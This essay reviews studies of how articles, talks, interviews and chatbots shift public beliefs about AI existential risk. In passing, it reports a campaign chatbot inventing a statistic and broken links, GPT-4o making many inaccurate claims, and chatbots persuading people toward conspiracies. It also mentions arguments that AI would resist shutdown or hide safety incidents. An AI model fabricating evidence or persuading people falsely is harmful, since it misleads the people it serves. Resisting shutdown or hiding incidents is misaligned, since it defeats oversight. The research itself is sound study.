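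Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Readers had some reason to doubt the 2026 forecast, since Todd's review of AI forecasts in October 2026 found no large effect on employment so far. Campaigners who name a very early date risk being disbelieved and later proved wrong.

The average can also hide movement in opposite directions. The 2060 forecast was reassuring to someone who expected AI to take over most jobs by 2040, but alarming to someone who expected it in 2100. The 2030 forecast was alarming to both. Rebuttals are aimed at people who think advanced AI is far off, which is another reason to test them on that group.

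An earlier forecast date may also affect fear of job loss more than fear of extinction. A 50-year-old can ignore a forecast that AI will take her job in 2060, because she will have retired by then, but she might still care about a catastrophe in 2060 that would kill her children. If earlier dates do matter more for job loss, the lack of a clear effect on job worries is discouraging for campaigners who rely on timelines.

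### Information about AI's electricity use

No experiment seems to have tested whether people can be talked out of the belief that power shortages will stop AI. The closest is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a preregistered study of 2,142 Americans. It concerns how AI's energy use affects the environment, and the researchers did not ask whether there would be enough energy for AI to keep improving.

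The experiment randomly assigned people to read either nothing (the control group) or a one-paragraph text. The positive text reported that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with other policies. The negative text reported that if Google used AI in every search, it would consume as much electricity as Ireland, and that AI's total consumption could rival that of the Netherlands or Sweden. Half of the texts cited a scientist or scientific study, and half cited a news article.

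The table gives the difference from the control group on scales from −100 to +100.

| Question | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI affect the environment well or badly? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI affect humanity well or badly? | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Will AI affect your own life well or badly? | +3.3 (not significant) | −5.7 |
| Will you use chatbots more or less in future? | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |
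| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |

The effects on beliefs about the environment are large. The negative text moved the average by 15% of the length of the scale, about twice as far as the catastrophic headlines moved beliefs about AI's capability for existential harm. This is probably because people had weaker opinions about the environmental question to begin with. The control group averaged 8.5, close to the neutral midpoint, and a striking comparison with Ireland may be the only fact many readers had heard on the subject. People may also have weak opinions about power shortages, which hardly came up when Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 why they were not worried about AI.

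Part of the effect may be artificial, because readers could easily guess what the researchers expected. After people had read the texts, the researchers also excluded the fastest 5% of each group and anyone who failed a question at the end about the study's topics. Neither problem seems likely to explain a difference of 29 points.

The information had almost the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. The negative text lowered beliefs about the environment by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited the news. That is mildly encouraging for campaigners without scientific credentials, but readers had little reason to think either source was biased. They might respond differently to a campaign group, or to an executive whose company sells AI.

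People who read any of the texts also felt less informed about AI and the environment than the control group, by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Brodeur and colleagues think many readers had never considered the energy AI uses alongside the energy it might save. A rebuttal could have the same effect. Somebody who was sure that AI would run out of power might become less sure without adopting the campaigner's view, and researchers would detect this only by asking how confident people were.

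A reply to the electricity objection could also make readers worry about the climate. To argue that power shortages won't stop AI, a campaigner might describe how many gas turbines companies plan to install. In this experiment, the text about high consumption made people more pessimistic about what AI will do to humanity. If a rebuttal did the same, a researcher who asked only a general question about concern might mistake worry about pollution for an effect of the argument about AI risk.

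The table also shows that an effect can shrink quickly as questions move away from the subject of the text. The negative text changed opinions about humanity by about a third as much as opinions about the environment, and support for regulation by less than a fifth as much. The result on regulation is also fragile, because it is significant only in a test that counts changes in the predicted direction. Similarly, Menon and Zhang found that forecasts of job losses raised concern about job losses but did not change views on what the government should do. Participants gave all of these answers right after reading, whereas a 2016 experiment with essays about AI risk also followed up later.

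A rebuttal to "the electricity will run out" should therefore have its largest effect on beliefs about electricity, and a smaller one, if any, on p(doom) or support for a policy. The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If effects shrank across questions as much as they did in Brodeur and colleagues' study, and answers to each question were about equally spread out, detecting a change in general views of AI would take about 8 times as many people as detecting a change in the belief the rebuttal addresses. Detecting a change in support for regulation would take about 29 times as many.

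## Before-and-after studies of articles, videos and talks

Most tests of longer messages, such as magazine articles and public talks, are before-and-after studies. They report larger changes than the randomised experiments do, but they have no control group.

### Ten articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that aims to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, ran its first study in December 2022. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports that the study had 500 American and Dutch participants from Prolific, 50 for each of ten media items. These included a 500-word Vox explainer, a CNN video, a clip of Elon Musk and three Dutch newspaper articles. Before and after reading or watching, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

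The researchers also counted how many people had become more aware of the risk. They counted anyone whose estimate rose as a success and everyone else as "no effect", including people whose estimate fell.

This rule can make random answers look like persuasion. Suppose 50 people all think the chance is roughly 10%, and each answers 5%, 10% or 15% at random every time. Of the nine equally likely pairs of first and second answers, three are rises, three are falls and three are ties, so about 17 people will give a higher answer the second time. Under this rule, an article that had no effect on anyone would be counted as having made a third of its readers more aware.

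The Observatory's rule can even hide the fact that a message backfired. In the first round of AI Impacts' poll, three times as many people lowered their p(doom) as raised it, but the rule would count that round as a success with 17.5% of readers and as having no effect on the rest.

A commenter, Vasco Grilo, raised this problem, and Otto replied that the full paper also compares averages. An average counts decreases as well as increases, so random answers would mostly cancel out and can't easily explain a rise of 6.8 points. Regression to the mean is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers didn't choose people for their low estimates. A demand effect, in which people give the answers they think the researchers want, is harder to rule out.

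The researchers also asked participants to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction. They counted it as a success if a participant added AI to the list or moved it up. The success rate ranged from 26% to 64% across the ten items and averaged 40%.

Random variation in answers explains little of this result. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, only about 7% of the American participants listed AI beforehand. If people had simply answered afresh the second time, about 7% would have listed it again, so at most about 7% could have counted as successes. But a person who has just read about AI may list it because it is on her mind, and she could put it third while still thinking the chance is 1%.

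Videos raised the estimated chance of extinction by 4.8 points more than articles did. This difference is statistically significant, but the study included only three videos, so one very good video could produce it. The CNN video seemed especially effective, and in the comments under Otto's post, Geoffrey Miller suggested that this was because it featured Stephen Hawking. Jakub Kraus pointed out that most of the video is an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects. He thought Barrat might be a good speaker. One video of each kind is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

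### The April 2023 follow-up

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study with seven new items and 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. It also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Both averages rose after every item.

| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Time article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
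| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video of the White House responding to concerns | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Time article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article quoting an AI "godfather" | about 4 | 0.9 |

The Fox News video raised the estimated chance of extinction about as much as The Economist did, but raised concern only half as much. The article by Barten and Yampolskiy raised the estimate slightly but raised concern by a fairly large amount.

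These differences could be due to chance. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of 50 has a standard error of 3 points, so a gap of 4 points is weak evidence of a real difference. A few people also seem to account for much of the rise after some items. For example, the CNN item had one of the larger increases in the mean but one of the smallest in the median.

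Participants also said whether AI companies should pause the training of systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months. The share who said yes rose from 24% to 39%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory, and support for a government-imposed pause rose from 22% to 35%. The Observatory gives 300 participants for these results, enough for six items, but lists seven. Views on policy barely moved in the randomised experiments on job forecasts and on AI's electricity use.

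The likely reason is that some of these items argued for a pause directly. Support for a pause was highest after the CNN and CNBC items, at 54% each, and both headlines call for one. Marcus, who made the case on CNBC, also argues that warnings of imminent AGI were wrong. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for a pause without first persuading people that AGI is close.

### Whether longer items have larger effects

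The Existential Risk Observatory compared the length of its English-language items with the share of people who added AI to their list of threats or ranked it higher. Longer articles tended to do better, as did longer videos, though the tendency was weaker for videos. There were exceptions, such as the Washington Post's article, which was about as long as Salon's but did much worse.

Campaigners should expect less from a 30-second reply than from a magazine article if length itself makes the difference, but the items also had different authors, arguments and publishers. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55–62% for Fox News, whose two items did worst on this measure. If the longer items came from more trusted publishers, trust alone could produce the pattern. People also have more time with a long article to work out what the researchers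 want to hear.

A fairer test is to randomly assign people to read a long or a short version of the same message. Travis M. did this in *Study Report*, for the website Clearer Thinking, in October 2025. In the study, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, including superintelligence. About half read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

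Travis M.'s conclusion that more detail doesn't meaningfully increase concern is a little too strong. If people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9, a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 points or more. Even the longer descriptions were only a few paragraphs, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from full-length articles. It is more relevant to choosing between a one-sentence rebuttal and one of several paragraphs, and it suggests the extra paragraphs add little concern, if any.

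### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

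Some of Soares's answers were short rebuttals like those campaigners publish. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he was asked about research into how AI reaches its conclusions and replied that this research is progressing too slowly to keep up with AI itself. He admitted that he didn't know how long the most capable AI would take, but said that "ignoring it right now is really stupid".

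Audience members gave their p(doom) before and after the event, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys the researchers could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 29 gave a higher answer, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 6 would occur about once in 8,600 tries.

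| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect if the arguments themselves persuaded people, since only newcomers hadn't heard them before. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might decide that they had known little beforehand, and those who hadn't might say they had heard the arguments before. That would produce the same pattern even if familiarity made no difference.

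The experts' result is weaker still. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, but only two of the ten moved at all. Even if experts were as likely to move up as people who knew "a great deal", there would be about a 1 in 12 chance that none of the ten did.

The audience could choose only from seven ranges, which the researchers converted to their midpoints. A move from 59% to 61% counted as a rise of 20 points, and a move from 41% to 59% counted as no change. The wide ranges also explain how the median could rise from 50% to 70% while the mean rose by only 6.4 points.

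Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised the event with the book's subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", and the audience chose to attend. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. People who come to hear about a danger may be easier to persuade than people who think it is nonsense.

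About 180 people attended, and 40 answered only the first survey. If all 40 kept their original estimate, the average rise would be about 4.4 points (6.4 × 89 ÷ 129). The rise could be lower still if some left because the talk annoyed them. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper, so both had an interest in the event's success. The surveys were anonymous, but the paper acknowledges that social pressure may have raised the answers.

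The main problem for judging the rebuttals is that the second survey came after the talk, the objections and Soares's replies. The talk could have raised p(doom) by 10 points and the objections lowered it by 4, or the talk could have done little until Soares answered Kestin, and the results would look the same.

An audience may react differently when sceptics can reply. In June 2023 two pairs of speakers debated whether AI research poses an existential threat, and the vote swung 3 points against that claim, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). The voting system apparently broke down and the organisers collected the final votes by email, so different people may have voted the second time, which could easily explain a 3-point swing.

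### Asking readers whether they changed their minds

The most impressive figure comes from the study with the weakest design, Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*. Wilson wants a mass movement to slow AI down, and he ran a pilot study to see whether brief texts could help build one. The 100 participants, 80 from Prolific and 20 from his friends and family, each read one of four texts and spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks.

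Wilson asked people whether the reading had changed their concern, without measuring it beforehand. Graham and Coppock found that people are bad at answering such questions. The answer options were also unbalanced, with one for "less concerned", one for "no change" and three for degrees of "more concerned". Someone who picked an answer at random would report more concern 60% of the time.

When AI Impacts asked people for their p(doom) before and after reading an argument, only 20% raised it. Wilson's figure was 79%, but he used different texts and measured a different outcome, so the gap isn't only due to how he asked. Still, we can't conclude from his figure that three minutes of reading makes four in five people more concerned.

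Wilson did assign the texts at random, so comparing them with one another is fairer. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest and a text about AI taking its goals too literally scored lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant. Longer texts didn't consistently score higher. The shortest, on expert opinion, took about a minute and a half to read and came second.

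Of the four stories, only the highest-scoring one has a character who answers objections. Two people argue about releasing a powerful AI, and when one points out that safety incidents are declining, the other replies that AI may just be getting better at hiding them. The objections are arguments against slowing down, not claims that AI is decades away, and the dialogue is only a small part of the story. A researcher could test the dialogue's effect by giving half the readers the same story without it.

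Wilson also describes which replies seemed to work in conversation. When people said that fears about new technology never come true, he answered that no law of physics guarantees that humans will always pull through, and this seemed to make some of them less sceptical. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and his friends may have seemed persuaded only out of politeness.

### How much of the change the messages caused

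These studies make it very likely that people give more worried answers immediately after reading, watching or hearing a case for AI risk. The rises are too consistent to be chance, and Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments found a rise even from a few headlines. The size of the effect is much less clear. The Observatory's items raised concern by 7–15% of its scale's range, compared with 6–7% for the headlines. Full articles and videos may be more persuasive than headlines, but demand effects could account for some of the difference, and the two scales measured different things.

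None of these studies measured the effect of a reply to an objection. At an event like the one at Harvard, the organisers could measure this with almost no extra work by randomly assigning half of the audience to take the second survey straight after the talk and the other half to take it at the end of the event. The difference between the halves would show the combined effect of the objections, questions and answers. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting an effect of 3 points would take about 390 people in each half, or roughly nine events of that size.

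## Long conversations compared with short answers

At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, about 180 people shared 13 minutes of audience questions, so most of them never got to raise the objection that mattered to them. In a one-to-one conversation, a campaigner can find out what that objection is, answer it, and then answer the next one. Such a conversation takes far more time per listener than publishing a paragraph, so it is only worth having if it changes beliefs much more.

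### Interviews with AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences and the other 5 from informal recommendations.

Gates asked each researcher when, if ever, AI would be general enough to replace people in all current jobs. He then presented two arguments, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers said what they thought of each argument and why, and Gates discussed their reasons with them. For example, someone who objected that companies would test AI before releasing it could get a reply to that point.

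Gates argues in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) that established researchers need this kind of dialogue because they have to fit a new idea into a worldview they have already worked out. Gates also thinks the relationship between the two people affects how open they are, apart from the quality of the arguments.

Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. That share is too high for the whole group, because Gates added the question partway through the project and tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. If the other 39 researchers had all said no, the share would have been 25%.

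Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of those who answered, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to take a new action in their work.

These numbers are encouraging for an hour's conversation with a specialist, but they are weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone. The follow-up question didn't specify a direction of change. A researcher could truthfully say yes because she had decided the arguments were worse than she expected, or because she had learned that AI alignment was a field of research (only 41% had heard of it). Graham and Coppock also found that such self-reports are unreliable. Without a control group, Gates couldn't separate the interview's effect from that of several months of AI news.

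The group was probably also unusually receptive. Gates recruited at least the 11 interviewees with published transcripts by cold email, which researchers who think the subject is silly can easily ignore. Gates paid those 11 people, which would have brought in some who weren't curious about the subject but might also have made the interviewees more polite about it afterwards.

In the interviews, 30 researchers said at some point that AGI would never arrive. Nine of them also estimated when it might, and in the four transcripts that Gates's team checked, they gave the estimate after saying "never". Perhaps talking it through made "never" harder to defend. But four of the nine put AGI more than 200 years away and three put it 50 to 200 years away, so most of them had moved from one reason not to worry, that AGI would never arrive, to another, that it was far off.

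### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

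Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Arguments may not have caused that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

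The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI could operate autonomously and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between two typical opponents' forecasts by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

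This is discouraging for campaigners who answer "it is decades away" with evidence of recent progress. If settling one of the best questions about the 2020s would close only 5% of the gap, a paragraph about what AI can do now is unlikely to close much more of it among people like these.

The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant area. This difference mattered, but they also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. A reply about timelines does not address those other three disagreements.

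When the Institute asked about the next thousand years and counted a wider range of harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the groups' estimates were close, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. So these sceptics didn't think that advanced AI was harmless, and timing may have been an important reason why many of them doubted the risk this century. It's hard to tell how much timing mattered, because the Institute changed both the period and the range of harms in the same question.

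Many of the sceptics also thought their own estimates of extinction risk, though low, were worryingly high. Bengio's argument for starting work on laws and treaties now might appeal to them more than a claim that AGI is close.

The Institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics were experienced forecasters. People with less settled views may be easier to persuade. Gates had the impression that researchers who had never thought about AGI were more likely to revise their estimates during the interview.

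### Conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot can hold thousands of long conversations at little cost, and researchers can randomly assign who gets one. The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only the 2,190 people who rated it 50 or higher.

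The treatment group then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of the theory and could see the reasons they had given. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone then rated the sentence again.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Costello and colleagues surveyed the first experiment's participants again after 10 days and two months, and found no significant return towards the old belief. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect would still have been 12.7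 points if all of them had gone back to their original belief.

These effects are much larger than any in the experiments on messages about AI risk. That could be because the conversation was long, because the AI answered each person's own reasons, or because it had good evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out which by removing one feature at a time.

Evidence mattered most. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

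Length mattered much less. Some participants talked to an AI told to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 for the standard version, and their belief fell by 13.8 points. The difference in effect between the versions could be due to chance, and the brief version is unlikely to have been more than about 1.5 points worse. Most people can read 588 words in under three minutes, so the brief version's replies still count as short rebuttals. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken the effect either, which is useful for campaigners who want to be open about their aims.

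### Whether the back-and-forth is necessary

In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues gave some people a single message that answered their stated reasons, with no chance to respond. The message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

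In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within 11 days of each event, participants argued with a chatbot, read a list of the known facts, or talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic.

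| What people read instead of having a conversation | Subject | Share of the conversation's effect |
|---|---|---|
| One message answering the reader's own reasons | Conspiracy theories | 79% |
| 200-word argument by GPT-4o | British politics | 71% |
| 200-word argument by GPT-4.5 | British politics | 66% |
| List of known facts | Attempt to kill Trump | 19% |
| List of known facts | Killing of Kirk | 13% |

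The shares in the last two rows are rough because the lists lowered belief by only about 1 point. But these shares are so far below the others that the type of text seems to matter more than whether people can reply. Readers have to work out for themselves how a list of facts bears on their belief, whereas in an argument the writer explains it. AISafety.info's list of forecasts is more like the fact sheets than PauseAI's three sentences are.

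*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that chatbots reduced polarisation about as much as static text did in two trials with 811 and 838 Americans, although participants enjoyed the chatbots more.

A campaigner also has to consider how many people will finish a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who talked for nine minutes on average, and they doubt that people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey. If a conversation is 41–52% more persuasive than a short text, the text has the larger total effect once it reaches about one and a half times as many people. A web page or video can usually do that easily.

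It remains unclear whether a reply should address the reader's own objection. The single message in *Just the Facts* did, but nobody in that experiment read a standard reply to the same conspiracy theory for comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation, which included telling some models in advance what the participant thought and why, added only 0.43 percentage points to an effect of roughly 8 or 9. But all of these participants could state their objections during the conversation, so the result is little guide to how well a prepared paragraph works when it answers the wrong objection. For example, even a good reply about timelines wouldn't address the objection of someone who worries less about AI because climate change seems more urgent.

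### Why a forecast differs from a conspiracy theory

Someone who thinks the Moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave can learn that the flag had a rod along its top edge. No comparable fact can show that AGI will arrive before 2050, so a chatbot arguing about timelines would have to rely on trends, expert surveys and reasons to be uncertain.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues' study gives some idea of what happens when evidence is scarce. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on advising caution. The conversations still lowered belief, but only by about 7 points more than irrelevant conversations did, roughly half the effect in the original experiments. They also didn't detectably raise trust in the official explanation. Similarly, someone who talks to a chatbot about timelines might become less sure that AGI is decades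 away without starting to think it is close.

The claim that electricity will run out may be easier to rebut. A chatbot can cite checkable facts about gas turbines, spare grid capacity and the growth of computing power, though the conclusion is still a forecast.

It is also harder to say what counts as success. When people believe a false conspiracy theory, any drop in belief makes them more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel implied roughly a 60% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2050. A conversation that lowered someone's confidence in that statement from 80% to 60% would bring her into line with the panel, while one that lowered it from 60% to 40% would take her away from it. A researcher who recorded only the change would count both as a 20-point success. (The AI Futures Project, which expects AGI much sooner, would call both of them improvements.)

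*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four experiments with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Chatbots that argued for the theory changed beliefs about as much as chatbots that argued against it. A large effect therefore doesn't show that a campaigner's chatbot is right, and a company that wanted the public to dismiss AI risk could probably build an effective one too.

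### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight strategies for persuading people. Telling the AI to use facts and evidence worked best, making it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. Strategies from psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

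But the AI became less accurate as it made more claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the conditions they estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A campaigner who checks every claim can therefore probably cut the false ones without losing much persuasiveness, as long as enough true ones remain.

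The conspiracy experiments suggest that an AI can be both accurate and persuasive. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of those conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. GPT-4 Turbo had an easier task than a chatbot discussing AI risk would, because the evidence supported its position. The evidence supports some claims a chatbot might make about AI risk, such as that AI has improved quickly, but not the claim that AGI will certainly arrive by 2030.

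More facts may not always make an AI more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four leading models on the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants, and found that telling the AI to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT less persuasive. A campaigner building a chatbot would have to test the model she uses.

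### A campaigners' chatbot on AI risk

*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) describes one such chatbot, which is already online. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing people of an existential risk.) Visitors to the website enter their age, profession and reasons for thinking that AI is unlikely to kill everyone, and the chatbot replies. MikhailSamin got the idea from conversations with people ranging from Uber drivers to the staff of members of parliament, in which he tried to work out what each person was missing.

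After a reply, the site asks how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". As of the October 2025 post, 24 people had answered, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, apparently out of 10.

These ratings show that some visitors found the replies useful, but not that the chatbot changed their beliefs about AI risk. The scale mixes how helpful a reply was with whether it changed someone's mind, and a reply can be very helpful to someone who already agrees with it. Some people who were already convinced gave the chatbot zero, while some AI safety researchers rated it well. MikhailSamin himself found the researchers' ratings suspicious because they had presumably not changed their minds. He worried most that people who leave ratings may differ from the site's other users.

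The chatbot also makes things up. One user, titotal, reported that it cited a 69% figure and a passage that weren't in the paper it named, and gave links that didn't work. MikhailSamin replied that the site warns about false links, that most conversations are about arguments and not surveys, and that the chatbot had told the same user that most experts don't expect AI to kill everyone. This only partly answers the complaint, because a visitor who sees only the invented figure will still leave with a false belief about what experts think.

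The chatbot can also argue for more than the campaigners need. In the discussion under *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, a second version of the post, another user says he told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded and should stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince him that all six were loaded. He already supported what the campaigners want, so the argument could only make him more certain of disaster.

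A commenter there suggested testing the chatbot on about 300 people by asking them the Existential Risk Observatory's question about the most likely causes of human extinction. That would be better than the ratings, but it would still lack a control group. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a chatbot that argues about AI risk.

The study closest to a trial on AI risk is probably *DeliberationBench* (2026), in which 4,088 Americans each discussed policy proposals with one of six language models. Half of its 12 topics were about how people interact with AI chatbots. The control group chatted with an AI about travel, because simply using a chatbot might teach people something about AI and so change their views. A trial on AI risk would need the same precaution, since a chatbot's fluency might convince someone that AGI is close, regardless of what the chatbot argued.

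Such a trial wouldn't have to be large to show whether the chatbot works at all. If the chatbot raises p(doom) by 5 points, answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, about 140 people per group would be enough to detect the difference between its effect and that of a chat about travel. Testing whether the chatbot beats a written answer would take many more people. If the written answer had 75% of the chatbot's effect, the difference would be 1.25 points, and detecting it would take about 2,300 people per group.

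## Rebuttals tested on climate, vaccines and other disputed subjects

Researchers have tested short rebuttals on other subjects, including climate change and vaccines. The closest parallel to the pages of PauseAI and AISafety.info is Skeptical Science, a website with more than 250 replies to misleading claims about climate change. John Cook founded it in 2007, and academics and volunteers maintain it. Some of its replies get more than 20,000 views a month.

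### A field test of climate rebuttals

*Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions* (Cook, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) tested the rebuttals on people who had reached them through a Google search. Between November 2021 and July 2025, Skeptical Science invited 858,016 visitors to take part. Those who accepted saw one statement related to the page, either a fact or a myth at random, and rated their agreement with it on a six-point scale. If they scrolled to the end of the rebuttal, they rated the same statement again. Of the 13,432 people who answered the first question, 6,261 also answered the second.

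The median time between the two questions was one minute. A referee of *Quantifying the Impact of Skeptical Science Rebuttals in Reducing Climate Misperceptions* (2025), an earlier draft, pointed out that some people might have scrolled to the bottom without reading. Cook replied that the fast readers hadn't affected the results in a preliminary analysis, and that some people normally skim websites. Visitors to PauseAI's page probably skim too, so in this respect the study is more realistic than one that pays people to read.

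Agreement with the myths and agreement with the facts both fell by small but statistically significant amounts. When Cook and colleagues combined the two measures into a single measure of accuracy, the improvement was not statistically significant. If the rebuttals had no effect on accuracy, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about half the time.

Cook and colleagues conclude that the rebuttals improved discernment, because agreement with the myths fell further than agreement with the facts. But their accuracy result makes this doubtful. About half the participants saw each kind of statement, so the average gain in accuracy is roughly half the gain in discernment, and the data don't clearly show either gain.

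People may also have become a little less willing to agree with any statement, fact or myth, the second time they saw it, whatever they had read in between. A control group that read an unrelated page would have shown whether this happened, but the study didn't have one.

Regression to the mean could explain the most encouraging result, that people who started with the least accurate beliefs improved the most. Someone who strongly agrees with a myth cannot become less accurate, and the 46.3% of participants who began with the most accurate answer could not improve. Random variation in answers would therefore produce gains among the least accurate people and losses among the most accurate, which is what Cook and colleagues found.

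They describe the correlation between people's initial accuracy and their improvement as strong, but it is only −0.1. Random variation alone would produce a correlation of about that size even if people's first and second answers correlated at 0.98, and few survey questions get answers that consistent.

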